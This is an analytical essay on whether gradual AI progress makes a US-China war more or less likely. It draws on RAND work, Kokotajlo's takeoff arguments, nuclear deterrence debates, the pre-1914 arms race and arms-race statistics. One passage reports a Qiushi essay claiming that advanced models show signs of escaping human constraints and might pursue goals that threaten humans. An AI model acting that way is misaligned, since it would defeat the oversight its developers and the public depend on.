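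In September, Zhou Li wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) that the gap between the best Chinese and American models kept narrowing, citing new models from three Chinese companies. That month, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, said that China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering" as Americans argued over whether AI might destroy humanity. The column said Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart. In October, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that huge spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). None of these writers seems to have expected China to lose a decisive contest soon.

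The strongest evidence against Mazarr's claim came on 16 November, when Qiushi published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean something looser, like an "intelligence burst", and that the essay may express the journal's view without marking a change of policy.

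Qing's essay is some evidence against Mazarr's claim that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual, because an intelligence explosion would not be gradual. But the essay is consistent with the claim that they see no strategic defeat approaching. Qing presents runaway AI as a danger that no country can handle alone, and never suggests that the United States might use superintelligence to defeat China. Qing criticizes the United States for export controls and exclusive clubs, and proposes common rules and cooperation, starting with subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief.

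Chinese writers can accept Delaney's premise that China would expect to become nearly powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, while doubting that this is about to happen. Published essays also reveal little about what Chinese intelligence officers tell Xi Jinping, and a government considering sabotage would have no reason to say so in a theory journal.

### Calm that comes from disbelief

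Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience or concrete evidence of it, which makes them less likely to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk if a rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

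A government may be calm about AI because it has examined the danger and found it small, or because it has not thought about it. Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power for specific reasons, such as decoys and the impossibility of a realistic test, and these would still hold after the release of a startling new model. But a minister who has always assumed that superintelligence is nonsense could quickly change his mind after seeing such a model.

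Inattention may still reduce the risk of war, even if it ends in panic. Suppose an American lead will become irreversible in 24 months. If Chinese leaders notice immediately and there is a 1 percent chance of war each month, the total risk is 21 percent. If they notice after 20 months, only four months of danger remain, and the total risk exceeds 21 percent only if the monthly chance of war is above about 6 percent. At 10 percent a month, the total would be 34 percent. The two governments would also have lost 20 months in which they could have negotiated.

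Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, has a similar worry. In December 2025, Ball thanked God that China did not seem convinced about AGI. But he added that catching up is harder for latecomers, and that dangerous outcomes were "very possible" if China changed its mind.

What officials doubt also matters. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that in September President Trump said people who warned about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". According to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), he said the only safeguard needed was a president with a high IQ. But Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins", so he doubted that AI would escape control but still expected it to bring power. Doubt about that power would do more to prevent a war, because the belief that the winner will gain a large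 and lasting advantage is among the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with attacks. Qing Yuan comes close to the reverse, taking loss of control seriously and saying nothing about one country winning everything.

These attitudes can change quickly. According to jacquesthibs, by 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump was saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on some joint guardrails.

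Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Keeping officials ignorant of what AI may do seems crazy, but convincing them of its power could make them more willing to attack. Mazarr's argument offers a partial way out, because an adviser can explain both why AI may be very powerful and why that power would take years to use. This works only as long as AI's power would in fact take years to use.

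### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI abilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. It would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and on who was behind AI-enabled attacks, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect its data centres, power grids and other systems, and prepare the public to cope when some of them failed.

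Mazarr wants an AI programme and a society that could survive a first strike and leave the country able to retaliate, as with nuclear forces in the Cold War. This should make an attack less likely to work, and so less tempting, whatever the attacker believes about superintelligence.

The promises are the weakest part. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and a state that gained a decisive advantage could break them anyway. Mazarr also wants the United States to invest so that it doesn't fall behind, but the argument holds only if China doesn't fall far behind either, and American export controls are meant to keep China behind.

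Two of the protective measures could themselves make an attack more likely. Mazarr suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure as well as dispersing and defending it. Hidden data centres are harder to attack, but they also make it harder for China to check that America is showing restraint, and a state that cannot check may attack on suspicion. Backup power and spare capacity don't have this drawback. Visible hardening could also give an attacker a reason to strike before the work was finished. Israel had a similar reason to attack Iran before Iran rebuilt its air defences.

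Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar, also for RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They intend the strategy to work however AI develops. That is an advantage over relying on gradual progress, because a country could build these defences without first determining whether superintelligence will arrive gradually or suddenly.

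## The case that a decisive advantage builds up unnoticed

Mazarr's case depends on the rivals staying fairly close. But two countries can stay the same number of months apart while the leader's AI becomes many times more capable than the follower's. If progress is smooth, no single release marks the change, and the follower may not realize what has happened until it can no longer stop the leader.

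### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

Suppose AI capability doubles every *T* months, and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader's AI is then 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower's. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 times if capability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months and 64 times if it doubles every month.

Progress is smooth in all three cases. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

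The ratio is a poor measure of power, though. There is no agreed unit of capability, and an AI that is 64 times as capable on some measure doesn't make its owner 64 times as strong. Suppose design takes half the time needed to field a new weapon, and AI speeds up only the design. An AI that designs 4 times as fast cuts the total time by 38 percent, and one that designs 64 times as fast cuts it by only 49 percent.

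### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took that forecast to mean that no single project could gain such a lead.

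He argued that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would have let one country defeat the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a leader could keep one. Spies and leakers would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project and still built its own bomb four years after the Americans did. An AI company could also live on investors' money for years without selling its best technology. It could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so it wouldn't have to discover more than the rest of the world combined.

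Parts of this argument are weak. Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50. The historical comparison is also hypothetical, since no country was ever 30 years ahead of all the others. Finally, a company with much better AI does not yet have the military power of a country with a much better navy.

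Kokotajlo himself found a different flaw. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 60 secret ideas and the follower discovers 10 a month, so the follower is six months behind. If the follower starts discovering ideas 12 times as fast, it needs only two weeks to find the same 60. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 720 secret ideas.

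The leader could manage that if each side relied entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

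The formula gives a growing gap only if the lag stays constant. If the lag falls from six months to two weeks while the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the leader stays 1.4 times as capable throughout.

So far the Chinese lag does not seem to have shrunk as AI progress sped up. CAISI's estimate of the lag for April 2026 was no shorter than Epoch AI's average since 2023, although the pace of progress had more than doubled well before then. This is weak evidence because the two estimates use different methods, but it suggests that the gap in capability has widened.

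Kokotajlo withdrew only the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead as general progress sped up. He still thought that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this length were plausible in AI. He also thought that one company might get a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start.

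Christiano doubted that a company could pull far enough ahead, but agreed that a major world power might, and might "eventually be able to win a war handily". He also agreed that this would take less time as progress accelerated. A company that refuses to sell its best technology loses income to competitors, who can spend it on chips, whereas a government can tax a whole economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano's concession therefore covers the United States and China, but it doesn't imply that either would fail to notice the other pulling ahead.

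### Copying and theft

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country might become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets larger, so the largest one pulls further ahead. Because smaller countries can trade with each other, the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all. The United States has about a quarter, but a US-led alliance already has more than half.

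Forethought considers copying the most serious objection. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Foreign customers can train their own models on an American model's answers, and they can take a robot apart to copy its design. A government could try to stop all this, but its own companies would want to keep selling abroad.

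Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as people do, and foreign engineers need a year to work out how a product was made, the leader will make a century's worth of ordinary progress in that time. Kokotajlo accepted the essay author's objection that the copiers would have AI too, but thought that AI six months behind might speed up research about 100 times less than the leader's. That figure comes from a scenario he helped to write, so it shows what a very fast takeoff would imply but isn't evidence that one will happen.

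Stealing a finished model is different, because the thief gets the results of every secret idea at once without having to understand them. Delaney thinks that if China could still steal models deep into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never get a large lead. But China might not be able to compete even with the same models, because it has less computing power. A follower with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only about a fifth as many copies.

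Theft may also get harder. Kokotajlo expects that once AI systems do the research, few people will know anything worth leaking, and the leader's AI will defend its networks better. The essay's author largely agrees, but thinks companies give away more through sales and publications than they lose to spies. If so, a government wanting to protect its lead would have to restrict exports and publication, which its rivals would notice.

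### One dangerous step or many small ones

People may also be more careful before one obviously dangerous step than during a long series of small ones. Before the first nuclear test, American physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had scientists check whether its new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Both questions had a definite deadline, because they needed an answer before anyone detonated the bomb or switched on the collider.

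When AI progresses in small steps, nobody is forced to ask whether the total risk is acceptable. Most people would refuse a single step with a 40 percent chance of disaster. Fifty steps that each carry a 1 percent chance are together about as dangerous, but a committee that considered them one at a time might approve them all.

The two examples prove very little. Both projects went ahead, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped if the scientists had been less sure. There are also counterexamples, such as the United States' ban on most uses of the pesticide DDT, which came after damage to birds had built up gradually over years. In all these cases, people were deciding whether to restrain themselves or their own industries. A rival government gets few of the benefits of American AI, so it has less reason to accept each step.

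### The nuclear objection

Even a very large lead in AI might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues this at length in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To cancel nuclear deterrence, AI would have to allow either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would be too complex to rehearse. If it needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only 37 percent. An attacker would add backups, but it would still have to rely on an estimate of its chances that it could not test.

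Besides building decoys, the defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and if it chose its moves at random, even a superintelligence could not predict them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by sea or that smugglers had already hidden in a city. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

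Fearon also doubts that economic growth would help much. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can win by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, even if it is much weaker.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment largely agree. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. But he also said that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, and that the Soviet Union was slow to respond. The US advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, but Winter-Levy thinks similar advantages could arise again if AI advances faster than states adjust.

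Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost has protected nuclear arsenals until now. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The country leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with satellites and underwater drones to find submarines.

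A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. Pimpale's example of a successful defence uses interceptors that cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. Production makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, so if AI eliminated every other cost, the total would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects components to get cheaper too, but production costs would still have to fall by at least two-thirds to reach a tenfold saving. And cheaper hardware would not solve Fearon's problem that nobody can rehearse the attack.

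### Outmatched with the arsenal intact

A country could lose a great deal while its nuclear weapons still worked. Fearon accepts that the first state to use advanced AI in war might seize territory that its opponent did not consider vital. If that state could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own, its conventional forces would be much stronger, at least for a time. A nuclear threat over a disputed island or a lost export market is hard to believe, so the leading state might win many such contests.

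This still falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

Being outmatched could still end a follower's chance of taking preventive action. China might be able to sabotage an American training run today. If better AI made American networks too hard to penetrate, China would lose its least dangerous way to slow the Americans down. Its nuclear weapons would still protect it from invasion, but it would have to choose between bombing data centres, which could start a nuclear war, and doing nothing. Pimpale likewise warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, before the leader has trained the AI that matters.

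### What a rival must overlook and what it need only allow

Much of this could happen in full view. Economic growth on the scale Forethought describes would be impossible to hide, and governments already watch for it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares countries' AI investment, performance and adoption, and discusses whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be just as visible. In these cases the leader could build a decisive advantage while its rivals watched, as long as they decided each year that the latest increase was not worth a war.

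A lead in research is easier to hide, but it doesn't depend entirely on secrecy either. China can know that American models are better without knowing how to match them.

The leader does depend on its rivals' ignorance when it uses AI to get more out of what it already has. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez, the interviewer, that if a state suddenly became much better at analysing the data its satellites and spies already collect, its rivals might not know. If they did know, they could move their launchers more often or build more decoys. Secret access to a rival's networks also lasts only until the rival finds it. These hidden gains could come from smooth progress, and analysts who are slow to notice gradual change would be especially likely to miss them. But such gains are a poor basis for a disarming strike, because the attacker could not be sure they would work until it was too late to turn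 back.

A rival that sees the danger may still not act, because it expects to catch up or fears retaliation more than decline. Delaney adds that a decisive advantage need not be "overwhelming", meaning large enough for the United States to get its way with almost no sacrifice. If subduing China would still require great sacrifice, the Americans might not try, and Chinese leaders might prefer to run that risk rather than act.

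Kokotajlo has since turned to ways of slowing AI down. Lawfare describes "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with others, in which the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research. That openness would make a hidden lead much harder to build. It would help less with a visible lead, because China would still have to decide how large a gap it would accept.

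## The case that tension rises steadily towards war

Steady AI progress could help cause a war between the United States and China even if the war starts over something unrelated to AI, such as a collision between two warships near Taiwan. A government that fears its rival's growing strength prepares for a fight, which alarms the rival into preparing too. Both may then be willing to fight over an incident they would once have settled.

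Suppose war would do a government 30 units of harm, while backing down over the collision would do it 5. If nothing else is at stake, the government backs down. But suppose it also expects to lose 27 units over the coming years as its rival's AI improves, and believes a war would prevent this. The AI threat alone would not lead it to fight, because 27 is less than 30. After the collision, however, keeping the peace would do it 32 units of harm (27 plus 5), so it fights. The 27 units could have built up in any number of small steps, and the collision need not reveal anything about AI.

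This works only if fear of the rival is already almost enough to justify war. If the government expected to lose only 10 units to its rival's AI, it would not fight unless it would also lose more than 20 by backing down. The government also has to choose to fight. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, the United States and China might attack each other's AI industries to weaken or coerce the other side, so AI companies could become targets even if the war did not start over AI.

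### The years before 1914

Europe's armies grew gradually before the First World War, and an assassination set off the war. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, reports that military spending by the six great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913. Much of the growth came through a series of army laws. Germany's peacetime army had stayed at just over 600,000 men for years but reached 811,000 in 1914, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Early that year the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said that excessive arms spending "must lead to a catastrophe", but he saw very little that anyone could do about it.

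A series of increasingly acute crises drove the build-up. In 1905 Germany challenged France over Morocco, and the French premier dismissed his foreign minister rather than resist. In 1909 Russia, still weak after losing a war to Japan, had to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and the humiliation spurred it to rearm. After a disappointing second crisis over Morocco in 1911, Germany started putting its army ahead of its navy. After war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Germany, France and Russia all adopted plans for larger armies. By early 1913 Europe had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than its normal peacetime quotas.

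On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. The military balance had not suddenly changed that month. German generals thought their army was in a fairly strong position, but expected French reforms to take effect by 1916 and Russian ones by 1917 or 1918. France and Russia felt able to risk a war that had been inconceivable to them five years earlier. The same gradual shift in power made Germany more afraid to wait and its rivals less willing to back down. A growing American lead in AI could similarly frighten China while making the United States more confident in a dispute over Taiwan.

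The historian Antulio Echevarria (2015) disagrees that the arms race caused the war. He argues in *Strategy and Arms Races* that it was more an effect than a cause, because governments built up their forces to deter and intimidate their rivals. Germany, for example, passed its army laws of 1912 and 1913 at least as much in response to its diplomatic setbacks as to Russia's recovery. Echevarria also points out that the naval race between Britain and Germany had ended by mid-1913, a year before the war.

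This is a good argument against the view that the arms race left leaders no choice but war. But weapons bought in response to one crisis could make a government bolder in the next, so the build-up could be both an effect and a cause. Stevenson considers it necessary for the war but far from sufficient to explain it. As late as the spring of 1914, German leaders were considering other ways to keep their advantage, such as building more railways or fortresses, and the assassination did not compel them to choose war instead.

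An earlier arms race ended peacefully. Between 1887 and 1893 Germany, France and Austria-Hungary all passed laws to enlarge their armies, and Russia enlarged its own without passing a law. In 1887 the German chief of staff wanted a preventive war against Russia, but Chancellor Otto von Bismarck refused. French fortresses made a quick victory in the west look unlikely, and German generals came to doubt that they could beat Russia quickly. The crises of those years had few lasting effects, and in 1897 Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed to respect the status quo in the Balkans. Tension between armed rivals can therefore fall, especially if neither side sees a quick way to win.

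### Counting arms races and wars

A few cases cannot show whether arms races usually lead to war, so political scientists have compared disputes with and without them. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured how fast each side's military had been growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates. The product was meant to be high only if both militaries were growing quickly. If both grew by 10 percent a year, it would be 100, compared with 20 if one grew by 20 percent and the other by 1 percent. But growth of 50 percent on one side and 3 percent on the other would give 150, so researchers using such a measure could mistake a one-sided build-up for a race.

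| | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's figures rely heavily on the two world wars, which Wallace split into separate pairs of countries. When three allies fight three enemies, this method can count one war as nine. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the index, and most of the effect disappeared. In the version shown in the table, a difference as large as the remaining one would arise by chance about three times in ten. Diehl also found that almost 77 percent of the wars began without a mutual build-up. But the data included so few arms races that Diehl could easily have missed a moderate effect.

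Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. The figures in the table, from a test using Diehl's measure, suggest that disputes were about three times as likely to become wars after an arms race, although roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed one did not.

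Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded that researchers still needed to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility caused both the arms races and the wars. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies, of which 60 percent follow an arms race, and 30 percent become wars whether or not they follow one. In another 200 disputes between milder rivals, the figures are 10 percent and 5 percent. Arms races have no effect on war within either group, but when all 300 disputes are combined, 24 percent of those that follow an arms race become wars, compared with about 10 percent of the others, which is close to Sample's result.

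As Wallace recognised, an arms race could be a useful warning of war even if it did not cause the war. But if hostility was the real cause, slowing the race would not make the two countries safer unless their relations also improved.

Sample's later work is more reassuring about the United States and China. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) found that mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. The pattern among major states disappeared after the Second World War, possibly because of nuclear weapons. Major states have also fought each other so rarely since 1945 that any remaining effect would be hard to detect.

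These studies measured military build-ups, whereas companies improve AI largely for commercial reasons. A new chatbot may therefore be weaker evidence of a country's intentions than a new army division. Closer equivalents to a military build-up would be placing hidden malware in a rival's data centres or rushing new AI models into military use.

### Ambiguity or speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be a long period before AGI when nobody knows how close anyone is to it. Kreps bases this on the security dilemma, described by Robert Jervis, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If states can't tell whether a rival's new ability is for attack or defence, they assume the worst and arm themselves. AI makes this harder to judge because outsiders can't count algorithms as they can count missiles. The longer the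 uncertainty lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge their rivals.

Kreps therefore argues that reaching AGI faster could make the world safer, as long as development is open enough for others to follow. She assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, but not each model's full design or training data. She hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. She acknowledges that a state may be reluctant to open up if it expects its rival to stay secretive.

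The assumption about transparency matters a great deal. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, for example, became public only about nine months after it began.

Kreps's main historical example also only partly supports her argument. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But those crises came after the invention of the atomic bomb, so uncertainty might also continue after AGI arrives.

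Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, considers speed itself dangerous. Competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. He notes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The Cold War balance took a long time to develop, as governments worked out theories of deterrence, held talks and agreed on ways to avoid misunderstandings, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to attack immediately, even with incomplete information.

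Brundage also warns of a "flash war" in which automated systems respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene, a term based on the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Such a war would be an exception to Mueller's claim that leaders choose to start wars, though Mueller thinks AI is unlikely to start a war on its own in the near term.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period before AGI will end soon, and little time is left to build institutions like those that made the Cold War safer.

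Mueller thinks the speed of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. The wars of 1870 and 1914 support this, because in each case German generals thought it better to fight before their rivals caught up. According to Stevenson, Germany's advantage really had shrunk considerably by 1914 but had not in 1870, so in 1870 a false belief was enough.

Beliefs depend partly on events, though. Fast progress gives officials less time to correct a mistake, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice.

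### A hair-trigger balance

MAIM could make this uncertainty worse. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that if each side threatened to attack before the other gained dominance, both would have to keep watching for a critical moment that would be very hard to recognise. Both sides would examine each other's AI projects with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

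This can be dangerous even if no critical moment ever comes. Suppose each of two governments reviews the evidence once a month and has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it must attack. The chance that at least one attacks is then about 1 percent a month, even though neither has done anything unusual.

In a 2026 essay, Mazarr quotes this warning and agrees with it, while also making the seemingly contradictory argument that gradual progress makes war less likely. In both works, AI progress offers no clear moment to attack. Governments that have promised to attack at the right moment become nervous and prone to mistakes because they cannot identify it. They do not need to identify it if they have instead promised not to attack and have made their AI industries hard to destroy.

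Mazarr's optimism therefore depends on policy as well as on the nature of AI. It is less justified if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the great powers are already in the situation MAIM describes. A government could also be on a hair trigger without announcing any doctrine, because its leaders believed a decisive moment was coming.

### When peace is impossible and when leaders miss it

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two ways rapid AI progress could lead to war. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. This could happen if one country was about to outmatch all the others and could not credibly promise to leave them any power, or if new technology made nuclear retaliation impossible. In a "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders do not reach it. They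 may misunderstand the situation, hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or refuse to give up any sovereignty. A leader might also gain personally from a war that was bad for the country.

The opening example with the collision can fit either description. If the rival could not credibly promise to reduce the expected loss of 27 units, the government's position would be close to fundamental instability. But if sharing AI technology would cut that loss to 20, the government would lose 25 units by staying at peace, even after the collision, and 30 by going to war. A war would then be a failure to navigate, since both governments could have avoided it.

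Cotton-Barratt thinks failures to navigate are probably easier to prevent. The essay recommends making sure leaders understand the strategic situation and reaching an early agreement on how to share the power that AI brings, because some governments may not be satisfied with money alone. AI might eventually help by inspecting a rival's projects without revealing all their secrets, though governments would first have to trust it.

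Slower progress helps with both problems, but small steps in quick succession do not. Cotton-Barratt is more doubtful about temporary pauses, because progress might be more explosive afterwards, or a state might continue in secret during the pause. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding.

### How the risk adds up

Slow progress has a drawback if every month of rivalry carries some risk of war, because the risk accumulates. If the risk is 1 percent each month, the chance of war is about 11 percent over one year and 45 percent over five.

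This puts the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage in terms of the monthly risk and the number of months. If faster progress shortened the dangerous period from five years to one, the total risk would fall unless the monthly risk rose above about 4.9 percent. Nobody has measured either risk, so the calculation cannot show whether Kreps or Brundage is right.

The monthly risk also need not stay the same. In the table below it always starts at 1 percent.

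| Monthly risk of war | Total after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| Stays at 1 percent | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| Rises by 1 percentage point every year | 11% | 30% | 84% |

If the risk keeps halving, the total stays below 22 percent however long the rivalry lasts. States can learn to live with a rival, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to some extent. After the Cuban missile crisis they set up a hotline, and later they agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. At a constant risk of 1 percent a month, they would have had less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding war between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Their average risk was probably well below that level, though they may have been very lucky.

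European governments had also survived several crises by 1914, but they drew more dangerous lessons from them. Russia and Germany each resolved to be stronger the next time, and after the second Moroccan crisis Kaiser Wilhelm swore that he would not "chicken out" again. Stevenson finds that repeated alarms accustomed leaders to the idea of war.
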